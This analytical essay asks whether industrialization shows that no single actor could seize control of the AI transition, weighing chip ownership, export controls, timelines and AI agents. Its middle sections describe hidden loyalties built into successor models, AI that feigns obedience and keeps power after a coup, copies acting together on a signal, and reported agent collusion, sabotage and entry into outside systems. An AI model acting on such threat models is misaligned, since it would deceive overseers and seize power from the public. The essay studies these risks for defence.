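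The world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, and no company could buy more than a small fraction of it. To own more than everyone else, a company would have to build machines that build more machines. Forethought generously assumes that the company acquires $1 trillion of such capital and then has nine months before it loses its monopoly. If the capital doubles every month, it grows to $512 trillion (1 × 2⁹), which exceeds everyone else's.

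The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time. Davidson's own estimate for the period just after AGI is about one year. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to less than $1.7 trillion in nine months and take more than eight years to pass $400 trillion, even if nobody else built anything. He later added that the company might start with much better AI than he had assumed, which would make faster doubling more plausible. The company would also have to keep the government from intervening while it acquired the means to produce weapons on a huge scale.

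A company can at least refuse any sale that would help competitors catch up, because it has a single management. It could therefore keep a larger share of its own progress than the United States could, though it starts with a far smaller share of the world's progress.

### How fast the transition may be

Forecast timelines for the transition became much shorter in late 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, who work with the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather use it with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without it. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

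Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their own forecasts had given this less than a 4% chance by November. Their model therefore predicted the recent past poorly, because it expected too little acceleration. Simpler extrapolations that do not depend on the full model put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

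How a 1.7-fold speedup changes the leader's lead depends on who gets it. Suppose the lead is six weeks, about the gap between the best laboratories' public models in October. If only the leader speeds up, it does 1.7 years' worth of work in the next year and gains more than eight months on its rivals. If all the laboratories speed up equally and the leader's private stock of ideas stays the same, its lead falls to three and a half weeks. The laboratories' similar scores suggest that several have AI that can help with research, but unreleased models could change that conclusion.

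Christiano now also considers a very fast transition possible. In a November interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if AI companies do not slow down. He thinks that if a developer delayed releasing such a system for safety reasons, there is a good chance that the system or the techniques for building it would leak or be stolen. Lifland and colleagues similarly think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman researcher, and perhaps the model itself.

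Theft of this kind would make it harder for one party to dominate, but it would spread the technology much less widely than the emigration of British mechanics did. A stolen model might be available only to the government that stole it. Two powers would then be far ahead of everyone else, each with a strong incentive to move before the other.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a slower transition. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), his median date for full automation is 2040. He and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself through better software alone, with a fixed supply of chips and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data. Kokotajlo thinks this will more likely than not produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at 10–20% over the next three years.

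Erdil's reason for expecting a delay until 2040 matters more here than the date itself, since a long wait could still end in a change sudden enough to allow a decisive actor. If better software were enough, most of the progress could happen inside one laboratory, which might keep it secret. But if progress also needs many more chips and much more data from the outside world, a laboratory would depend on suppliers and customers who could also help its rivals.

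## Who holds the scarce inputs: coal and engines compared with chips

If AI needs a growing supply of chips to progress, whoever controls the chips might be able to control the transition. The argument from industrialization assumes that no single party can do this, because many will hold the necessary inputs, as many once held coal and steam engines.

### Coal and steam engines

Britain mined more than half of the world's coal in 1860, but this gave it little power over its main rivals, because Belgium, France, the German states and the United States all had their own coalfields. By 1913 the United States was mining nearly 40% of the world's coal, and Britain and Germany about a fifth each. Ownership within Britain was also scattered, with about 1,400 companies still mining coal there in the 1920s.

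Steam engines were just as widely held. British workshops built roughly 2,200 in the eighteenth century, and Boulton and Watt made fewer than 500 of those. In 1838 the US Treasury put the number in the United States at about 3,000, spread among mills, steamboats and railways. An owner could run an engine for decades without the maker's help.

Coal gave Britain power over those who had no other supply. During the First World War, Britain refused fuel to neutral ships that would not follow its blockade rules, which worked because it controlled so many of the ports where ships took on coal. It could not put the same pressure on German factories, because they burned German coal.

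### How electricity became concentrated

Ownership of American electricity was scattered at first but later became more concentrated. The number of private electric systems grew from about 2,800 in 1900 to 6,500 in 1920 (Abel 1999, *Electricity Restructuring Background*). Early plants produced direct current, which was expensive to send far, so each had to be near its customers. Alternating current and steam turbines then made large systems cheaper to run than small ones, and companies began buying one another.

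Between 1929 and 1932, 16 groups generated 76.4% of the electricity from privately owned utilities, and three of them generated 44.5%, according to a 1995 report by the SEC, the US financial regulator. The SEC Historical Society identifies the three as J.P. Morgan's United Corporation, Samuel Insull's companies, and Electric Bond and Share.

The owners of these groups needed little money to control them, because they used chains of holding companies (companies that exist to own shares in others). Suppose a power company has raised $80 million from bonds and non-voting shares and $20 million from voting shares. Just over $10 million buys a majority of the votes. If a holding company raises that $10 million in the same proportions, about $1 million buys control of the holding company, and with it the $100 million power company. Some real chains had ten layers. In 1931, people whose shares were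 worth less than 1% of the assets controlled five of the groups.

State governments could not regulate companies that operated across many states, and the Supreme Court struck down many of the states' attempts at economic regulation. After the 1929 crash, when 53 holding companies went bankrupt, Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935. The act generally limited each holding company to one connected system in one region and abolished holding companies more than two levels above the firms that supplied the power. Holding companies had to give up 928 of the 2,419 electric and gas companies that came under the SEC's authority between 1938 and 1962.

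A few owners can still end up controlling a technology that thousands of firms have adopted, if large systems are cheaper to run than small ones. The US government proved stronger than the owners of the utility holding companies, but it acted slowly. The investigation that the Senate ordered in 1928 took seven years and filled 101 volumes, and most of the holding companies did not register with the SEC until 1938. If the AI transition runs 10 to 100 times as fast as industrialization, it could be over before a similar investigation finished.

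The utilities were also easier to break up than an AI company might be. Many were deep in debt, and large customers could install their own generators, as most factories with electric motors once did.

### Who has the chips

Epoch AI measures computing power in "H100-equivalents", each equal to the power of one H100, an AI chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The table compares the computing power the main companies owned with what the leading AI developers used, drawing on Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

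| Company | Owned (millions of H100-equivalents) | Used by its leading AI developers (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 | 1.6 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | no estimate |
| Amazon | 2.5 | no estimate |
| Meta | 2.25 | 1.0 |
| Oracle | 1 | no estimate |
| OpenAI | very few | 1.7 |
| Anthropic | very few | 1.2 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | most of what it used | 0.6 |
| All Chinese companies | 1 | no estimate |

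Some of these estimates are rough. Google's AI laboratory, for example, may have used anything from 1 million to 2.5 million.

Epoch AI finds that the five largest American owners had 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google, Microsoft and Amazon alone had about 55%. Ownership of AI computing power worldwide is therefore more concentrated than ownership of private electricity generation was in the United States just before Congress intervened.

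The gap between countries is wider still. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, less than any one of Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta, and their share has been falling. That figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. One estimate puts smuggling in 2024 at over 100,000 chips, only about 0.5% of the world total.

Britain was nearly as dominant in the new industries of the 1850s, but its output came from many firms that competed to sell their machines abroad, whereas five companies hold most of the American chips.

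The companies with the best models are mostly not the ones with the most chips. OpenAI rents its computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google, so Google supplies one of its main competitors. This limits what OpenAI or Anthropic could do alone, since a supplier that felt threatened could refuse to renew a contract.

Spending plans for 2026 do not point to a single winner either. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune, 2026) puts capital spending by five technology companies at up to $828 billion. Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These figures include non-AI spending, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses. Amazon, the biggest spender, accounts for just under 30% of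 these four companies' total, far less than the other three combined.

### The companies that make the chips

Chip production is even more concentrated than chip ownership. Nvidia designs the chips that supply most of the world's AI computing power, but TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures them. TSMC also makes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. To print the finest circuits, it uses machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, sells. Coal mining had no equivalent, since anyone with a coal seam and some miners could dig.

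Each of these companies could do enormous damage by refusing to supply a customer, but none could use that power to control the transition, because each needs the others and making chipmaking machines does not give ASML an advanced AI. Forethought points out that if the United States cut itself off from trade, it would have to rediscover everything ASML has learned before it could expand its chip production.

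China has been trying for years to build its own supply chain, and Huawei is its leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips. Huawei's chips are improving, but Nvidia's output is growing much faster.

### American export controls

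The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls also cover chips made abroad with American technology, so Washington can limit which customers a Taiwanese factory supplies.

American policy on chip exports has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce it. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* relaxed the controls on China. Officials had refused most applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 there, but would now judge each on its merits. The rule capped each exporter's shipments of a given chip to China and Macau at half the number it sold for use in the United States.

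Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing held back most of the chips to reduce China's dependence on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, describes about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong in November 2026 whose owners were waiting for Chinese approval. An H200 counts as roughly one H100-equivalent, so this stockpile was more than half the size of Chinese companies' entire stock of AI chips at the end of 2025. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping the chips and had no current plans to resume. China's shortage is therefore partly its own government's choice, because Beijing could ease it by accepting chips it has so far turned away.

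A stricter American rule took effect two days later. Chinese companies could previously avoid the controls by renting chips in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s. Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer is American. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department considers chips sent to those five countries more likely than most to be diverted elsewhere.

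Export controls on AI chips probably work better than Britain's ban on exporting machinery did. Foreign workshops could copy a spinning machine, but Chinese engineers who take apart an H200 still have no factory that can make one. Smuggling continues, as it did under Britain's ban. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China through Malaysia.

### How chips could become power

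Computing power determines how much work an AI model can do, because copying a model costs almost nothing but every copy needs chips to run on. Suppose that one H100-equivalent can run one AI office worker day and night. A person works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so each H100-equivalent would do the work of about four people. At that rate, the chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 would do the work of about 4 million people, and those of the five big American owners would do the work of about 60 million.

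The true number of workers per chip could be far higher or lower, but the ratio would stay at about 14 to 1 even if both sides ran the same model. This makes the spread of knowledge less reassuring, because a government that steals the best model can still run only as many workers as its chips allow.

The supply of chips also limits how fast research can go. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training, and the rest to serve customers. A laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time. A laboratory with twice as many chips can test more ideas, though probably not twice as many useful ones. Once AI does most of the research, the same chips will run both the AI researchers and their experiments.

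Better models then earn more money, which buys more chips and so more AI workers. Forethought's model of one country outgrowing the rest has the same feedback loop. An industrialist could also reinvest profits, but each new mill needed more people to work in it.

An owner of chips could also gain power by withholding them. If banks, hospitals and armies came to depend on rented AI, the threat to switch it off could be as effective as Britain's refusal to refuel neutral ships. The threat would be much less effective if there were several suppliers and customers could move between them.

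### Reasons to doubt that anyone can corner the supply

No company owns a majority of the chips. Google owns the most, with a quarter. Among developers, OpenAI used only about 10% more computing power than Google's laboratory and about 50% more than Anthropic, and both gaps are smaller than a year's growth for any of the three. China's 5% share is a million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as Anthropic was using. If Beijing took over every Chinese data centre, it could run only one project the size of a leading American laboratory's, and it would have to take the chips away from Chinese businesses.

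Chips also go out of date quickly, so nobody can buy a lasting advantage with a single purchase. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later, so its whole 2023 stock would be only 6% of the later total. A newcomer with enough money can therefore catch up quickly, provided that TSMC and Nvidia will sell to it. A country that cannot buy new chips falls behind just as fast, so rapid ageing helps rich companies in friendly countries and hurts China.

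Better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for any given task, but this does little to change relative strength. If a new method lets every chip run ten times as many AI workers, an actor with 14 times as many chips as its rival still has 14 times as many workers. Efficiency matters most for dangerous abilities that need only a few copies of a capable model, such as finding flaws in a rival's software. An actor with few chips will eventually gain these abilities, and may then be able to deter one with many more.

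Data centres are hard to hide or defend. OpenAI's computing capacity drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. The host government can cut off the electricity, send inspectors or seize the buildings, and a foreign enemy can find and bomb them. A company that tried to take over the world from its data centres would need the host government to be unaware, unwilling to act or already under the company's influence. This is a strong reason to doubt that a company could become a decisive actor, but it gives the host government more power.

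### From a few holders to one

Five competing companies are not a decisive actor, however much they own between them. Nor were the three utility groups, none of which could dictate terms to the country. The premise that many parties hold the inputs is false for AI, but the conclusion that nobody can take control could still be true if the few holders stay independent of one another.

One of several similar AI companies could turn a lead in computing power into a dominant position in about two years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and expects that the leading laboratories together may take a much larger share within a few years. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025. If it did so twice more while the world's supply only doubled each year, a share of 12% would become 48%. This is unlikely, because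 its competitors are also growing fast and will bid for the same chips.

The US government could bring the holders under common control much sooner. It has legal authority over the five largest owners of AI computing power and over Nvidia, and its export rules give it authority over much of what TSMC may sell. So far it has used that authority mainly to keep chips from China and has left American companies to compete. If it took command of the five owners' data centres in an emergency, it would control more than 70% of the world's AI computing power. No government had comparable control over coal or steam engines during industrialization.

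That hold would still depend on Taiwan. If a war or blockade stopped TSMC's production, American companies would keep the chips they had but could not replace most of them as they aged. Huawei's output, now tiny compared with Nvidia's, would then be a large part of the world's supply of new AI chips.

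## Machines that act: where the comparison with tools fails

A government that took control of 70% of the world's AI computing power would gain labor as well as machinery if the chips ran AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps with little human direction. Steam-powered factories needed workers, and rifles needed soldiers willing to fire them. The argument from industrialization assumes that AI will be a tool in the same sense, so anyone who wants power will still need many other people to cooperate.

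The need for other people's cooperation has defeated people who had already seized a capital city. In March 1920 a brigade of German soldiers occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, as chancellor. The elected government fled. Trade unions called a general strike that cut off the city's electricity and water, civil servants refused Kapp's orders, and the central bank would not give him money. He gave up after four days. If obedient machines had run the power stations, the ministries and the bank, the strike would have achieved very little.

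AI agents could undermine the assumption in three ways. They could replace the people whose consent rulers need, many copies of one model could act as a single actor, or people could lose influence to AI without anyone trying to take it from them. None of these depends on Yudkowsky's claim that self-improving AI is new in kind.

### What agents can do in late 2026

The usual measure of an agent's ability is its 50% time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human expert time, at which the agent should succeed half the time. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach a working year in about 20 months.

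The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual variation between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An estimated horizon of one 40-hour week could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

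Agents are also much better at work a computer can check than at work that needs judgment. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and no model met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that extrapolated time horizons at an 80% success rate were 33 times as long as a figure from inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as one from inside Google.

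Agents can already work in very large teams if the work divides neatly. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Their combined hours equal about 14 years of work for one person. One agent led the other 999, and no researcher steered them, but they started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from an earlier proof.

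Agents do not always stay within the limits their developers intend. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that models under test had entered real outside systems.

Today's agents could replace some civil servants and military officers, but not a whole civil service or officer corps, because running a country takes a great deal of judgment. The range of work the agents can do is growing quickly.

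### Ruling without wide support

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers future AI that is better than the top human experts at skills such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. With such AI, a small group or even one person might be able to seize power, including in an established democracy.

One mechanism is AI that is openly loyal to a leader. Suppose a government replaces soldiers with robots during an international crisis. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first if the two conflict. The robots might then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused. A president could get similar obedience from the civil service by replacing officials with AI that makes only minimal legal checks.

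The loyalty could also be secret. If AI did most of a company's research, its chief executive could order the AI to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would build it into the one after. If the armed forces eventually bought systems developed this way, the executive could control those systems without holding public office. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, but Forethought considers this deception basic and easy to discover. A hidden loyalty would be harder to detect if the company's AI were much better than the auditors' AI.

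A few people could also keep the most capable AI to themselves. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and executives could demand versions without safety restrictions. If AI replaced most of the researchers, hardly anyone else would know what the newest model could do. The executives could use it to plan a conventional coup, or to hack robots the army had already deployed. They might not need many robots, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

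These mechanisms reinforce one another. For example, someone with sole access to the best AI could use it to hide loyalties that nobody else's AI could detect.

A coup avoids most of the obstacles that face a company or country trying to outgrow its rivals. The plotters do not need to own most of the world's factories or be 30 years ahead in weapons, because they take over a state that already has an army. Forethought thinks the danger would be much greater if one project led all the others, but still serious if several were equally advanced.

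If the plotters succeeded, they would become a decisive actor for the people of that country, as France became for Algerians through colonial conquest. They would be decisive for the whole world only if the country were also far ahead of all others. Forethought thinks very rapid AI progress might give one country such a lead.

The plotters would be most vulnerable before the coup, while they still depended on people. Officers and officials would have to let AI replace them, and they could refuse. An army of robots would threaten officers' authority far more than radio threatened the authority of US Navy officers. But Forethought expects competition between armed forces to overcome much of this reluctance. A group that could secretly build its own weapons would not need the army to adopt AI.

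The AI would also have to be obedient. If it only appeared obedient, it could keep power for itself after the coup, when the plotters had removed the people who might have stopped it.

Forethought proposes that developers train AI to refuse requests to help with coups or to build hidden loyalties into other models, and that independent groups test whether it refuses. It also recommends that developers secure their models against their own executives as well as outside thieves, and share their best capabilities with several independent parties. It says governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and never let one person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

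Each soldier in a human army can refuse an order, which is a safeguard nobody had to design. If robots from one supplier all respond to an order in the same way, an army with four suppliers has only four chances of a refusal. The robots would also have to judge whether an order was illegal, and Forethought notes that people may be reluctant to trust them with that. A powerful leader could remove many such safeguards, so it is important to adopt them before anyone has a clear chance to seize power.

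### Copies that might act as one

Suppose 10,000 companies each rent 1,000 AI workers from the same developer. Official statistics would show 10,000 competing firms, but all ten million workers would be copies of one model, with the same tendencies. If those tendencies included a hidden aim, the workers would amount to a single very large actor that doesn't appear in the statistics. Forethought makes a similar point about secret loyalties, noting that an entire AI workforce could come from a few compromised systems.

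Steam engines from one workshop could all have the same defect, but they could not act together. Copies of an AI model might be able to, even without communicating. If each copy tended to disobey once it judged that disobedience would succeed, the same news could lead all of them to that judgment on the same day. Someone who had trained the copies to be secretly loyal could also choose in advance a signal for them all to act.

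There are good reasons to doubt that ordinary copies of a model would conspire like this. If two copies negotiate a price, one for the buyer and one for the seller, they have opposing goals as well as different instructions, information and owners. To conspire, they would need an aim that mattered more to them than their tasks, and a way to pursue it without their owners noticing. Two lawyers who attended the same school can still oppose each other in court, though copies of a model have far more in common than the lawyers do.

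Experiments give some support to both sides. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes tests in which groups of Claude agents variously failed to coordinate, colluded, and engaged in sabotage. Agents work well together when one can use another like a tool, by sending a clear request and receiving a result. They have more trouble when they must treat one another as long-lived equals with separate goals.

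These difficulties may not last. Martin reports that in Anthropic's early attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The proof Anthropic published in September 2026 took dozens of agents 11 days, and they needed a specialized platform and a researcher to direct them. By November, 1,000 agents needed only general-purpose tools, such as a shared database, and finished about nine times as fast. The larger team and the earlier results explain some of the improvement. All the agents had instructions to work towards one goal, so the experiment is evidence that copies can cooperate when told to, but not that they would conspire against their owners.

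For now, it is easier to see how the developer could act as the single party. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change every customer's copy with one update, whereas Boulton and Watt could not alter an engine after selling it. Customers who run open-weight models on their own chips avoid this risk but still face the risk of a hidden flaw in the weights.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have models of similar quality, so no developer supplies the whole market. Copying could therefore reduce thousands of apparently independent parties to a handful. To reduce them to one, a single developer would have to win nearly all the customers, or models from different developers would have to collude.

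### Losing influence when nobody takes it

People could also lose power with no coup and no conspiracy among machines. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because they depend on human work and thought. That dependence means they would fail if they neglected people completely. AI that replaced this work would weaken both kinds of influence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a danger that does not come from a single agent or defining event.

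Workers have received about 60% of American national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Most people can influence what firms produce because they have wages to spend. But a firm that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that lets faster, cheaper AI make them. People also have less reason to train for work that AI may soon do, so employers come to rely on AI even sooner.

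Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose human consumers start with 70% of all spending, and their spending doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold. They would be twice as rich, but their share would fall to 1.4%, and firms would have little reason to consider what they wanted. This relative disempowerment would become absolute if businesses run by AI outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so that many could no longer afford necessities.

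Ideas have always needed people to spread them. A movement that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI wrote, recommended and consumed much of the world's media, a harmful idea could keep spreading without human followers. An early, minor example is "Sydney", an erratic personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. News stories and users' posts about it became training data for later models, and a few lines of text could prompt similar behaviour in other companies' models.

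Culture made for people might still flourish. Kulveit and colleagues compare this milder outcome to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is in some ways more vibrant than ever even though they have little influence over the countries around them.

States have needed citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and staff the government. Kulveit and colleagues, citing the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that this need encouraged rulers to provide schools and extend political rights. If taxes on AI profits funded the state and machines did its work, a government would lose much less by ignoring its citizens, even if it still held elections. It could also use AI to influence what citizens believed.

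Oil-producing countries are a partial test of the argument, because their governments can also raise money without taxing much human work. Saudi Arabia fits the argument, since it holds no national elections. But Norway was a democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969 and has remained one. Strong institutions can evidently survive this kind of income, at least in a country that still needs its people to work as nurses, soldiers and officials.

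Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not notice the shift in power or coordinate to stop it. Economic growth and apparent prosperity could hide it. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Favourable laws would raise their profits further, and voters would find it harder to use one part of society to protect another.

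In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes this account for including only the feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, the account shows a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although conflict and organized resistance would probably change the outcome. He thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause a sudden social upheaval before the technology arrived, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on a sound bank.

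British industrialization supports his criticism. Workers formed unions, Parliament limited factory hours, and most men eventually gained the vote. But much of the workers' bargaining power came from the threat to stop work, which AI would remove. Pensioners are a better guide to what might happen then. They cannot strike, but governments in rich democracies still pay them large sums, partly because they vote. Formal rights can protect people whose labour nobody needs, though pensioners have always lived in countries that needed other people's labour.

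### What happened to the landowners

Even if people owned the machines and could live on the profits without working, ownership might not protect their position. Britain's landowners were in a similar position in 1760. They dominated Parliament and owned most of the country's wealth at a time when industrialization needed enormous investment. Yet industrialists who started with far less overtook them, and within two centuries the aristocracy had lost nearly all its political power.

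The landowners' experience suggests several ways human owners could lose their position. The best investments may be in new kinds of property that existing owners do not understand. Fast-growing firms may need little outside money, as when a mill owner used the profits from one mill to build the next. Owners may also have little real control over managers who know far more about the business, which would be a greater problem if the managers were AI systems working faster than any shareholder could follow.

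Even if only a small share of new wealth goes to others, the effect compounds. Suppose human owners begin with everything, but their holdings grow by only 90% each time the economy doubles. After ten doublings, they own 60% of the total. If their holdings grow by only 50% each time, they end with 6%, although they are 58 times as rich as when they started.

The British example is less clear-cut than this arithmetic, because landowners kept much of their wealth and power for a long time. Some had coal under their estates, and others collected rent from towns built on their fields. The Marquess of Salisbury, whose family had owned large estates since the seventeenth century, was prime minister until 1902, and the House of Lords could block most laws until 1911, about 150 years after industrialization began. At Christiano's "10x-100x" pace, the same period would last between 18 months and 15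 years.

The landowners also lost their position to other people, whom they could join by buying railway shares or marrying into industrial families. Successful manufacturers could also buy country estates and enter the House of Lords. People could not become AI systems in the same way. But human owners would start with a legal advantage that the aristocracy lacked. A manufacturer could own a factory in his own name, whereas an AI agent cannot legally own anything unless people change the law, though it could still control property that belonged to someone else.

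However, the landowners' position declined even though they wrote the laws. In 1846 a Parliament full of landowners repealed the Corn Laws, which had protected British grain from foreign competition. From the 1870s, steamships and railways brought in cheap American grain, and farm rents fell. The parallel is therefore good evidence that owners can lose their relative position peacefully while the law still protects their property, but weaker evidence that AI systems, rather than a new group of human owners, would replace them.

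### One ruler or none

An AI-enabled coup is the most direct way a decisive actor could emerge, at least within one country, because whoever staged it would not need other people's consent. Copies of a model could also produce a decisive actor, but only if they acted together on a shared aim or their developer used them as one force.

Gradual disempowerment would be dangerous because it would have no decisive actor. A firm that kept its human staff would lose customers to its rivals, and a country that limited AI might fall behind its neighbours, so each could see the danger but be unable to avoid it alone. Competition between several equally strong developers makes it harder for any of them to seize power, but it also increases the pressure to replace people.

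## Whether industrialization is the right precedent

The Industrial Revolution happened only once. Even if we knew exactly why nobody took control of it, we would still need reasons to expect the same of AI and to rely on this episode rather than another.

### When an analogy supports a conclusion

Two things can be alike in many ways that give no reason to expect a further similarity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) notes that "has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as" among line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect line segments of equal length to do so. Similarly, AI and steam power have both frightened workers and made some investors rich, but these similarities have little bearing on whether one party could take control.

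A similarity between two cases can count against the conclusion drawn from an analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. But cold makes life harder, so life was more likely on Mars 3.5 billion years ago, when the planet was probably warmer and less like Antarctica. Slow adoption may be a similar case. Gradualists count it among the causes that kept power divided during industrialization, yet slow electrification helped Britain stay ahead of Russia. If AI also spreads slowly, that could favour whoever leads.

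The philosopher Mary Hesse required an analogy to have a causal link between the shared features and the inferred result. She also rejected an analogy if the new case lacked something essential to the old one. For example, physicists developed the theory of heat conduction partly by comparing heat with a flowing fluid. She thought the comparison became unacceptable once they discovered that the total amount of heat, unlike the amount of fluid, can change.

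The encyclopedia calls her causal requirement "arguably too restrictive", because a strong correlation can be enough. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed 12 properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning as they did electricity. He knew of no causal connection between the 12 properties and this attraction. But he could test his prediction with an experiment, which nobody can do for an AI transition before it happens.

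Paul Bartha, another philosopher, sets two conditions for a good argument by analogy. The known case must show a clear connection between the shared features and the result, and the new case must not differ in a way that would break that connection. In the case of industrialization, the connection is unclear, because the European powers were balancing one another before they had many factories, and Britain seldom tried to dominate them. The connection may also fail to hold for AI, because a few companies own most of the chips and AI agents could do work that rulers have always needed people to do.

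Even an analogy that meets Bartha's conditions shows only that a conclusion deserves investigation, not how probable it is. That is enough for a historian choosing a research topic, but a government deciding whether to ignore the possibility of a decisive actor would need to know that one was unlikely.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on what counts as similar

Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 debate was partly about which past events belong in the same class as advanced AI. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts.

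Hanson argued that every comparison ignores some details, and that its purpose determines which ones matter. A hammer and a mask with similar texture and colour are alike for someone decorating a wall, but not for someone packing a tool kit. To predict how machine minds would arrive, he wanted to compare the features that economists use to study innovation and growth. He thought the arrivals of humans, farming and industry were all relevantly similar to that of machine minds by this standard. He said thousands of researchers had tested these ideas over decades, whereas Yudkowsky was relying on his own theory.

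Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had almost assumed his conclusion by using one word, "singularity", for all these past events and for self-improving AI. He asked why these events should have similar causes. We can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates from the fact that it has killed other people, or from what it does to nerves and muscles. Only the second method works for a case unlike any before it, and Yudkowsky thought self-improving AI was such a case. For example, the steady improvement of computer chips depended on how fast human engineers think. If machines that think a million times faster take over the engineering, the old trend is no longer a good guide.

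Yudkowsky would compare self-improving AI only with the origin of life, and only in size. He did not use the comparison to predict that a single AI would win, although it might seem to favour a decisive actor because all living things descend from one early molecule that copied itself and had no outside partners to trade with.

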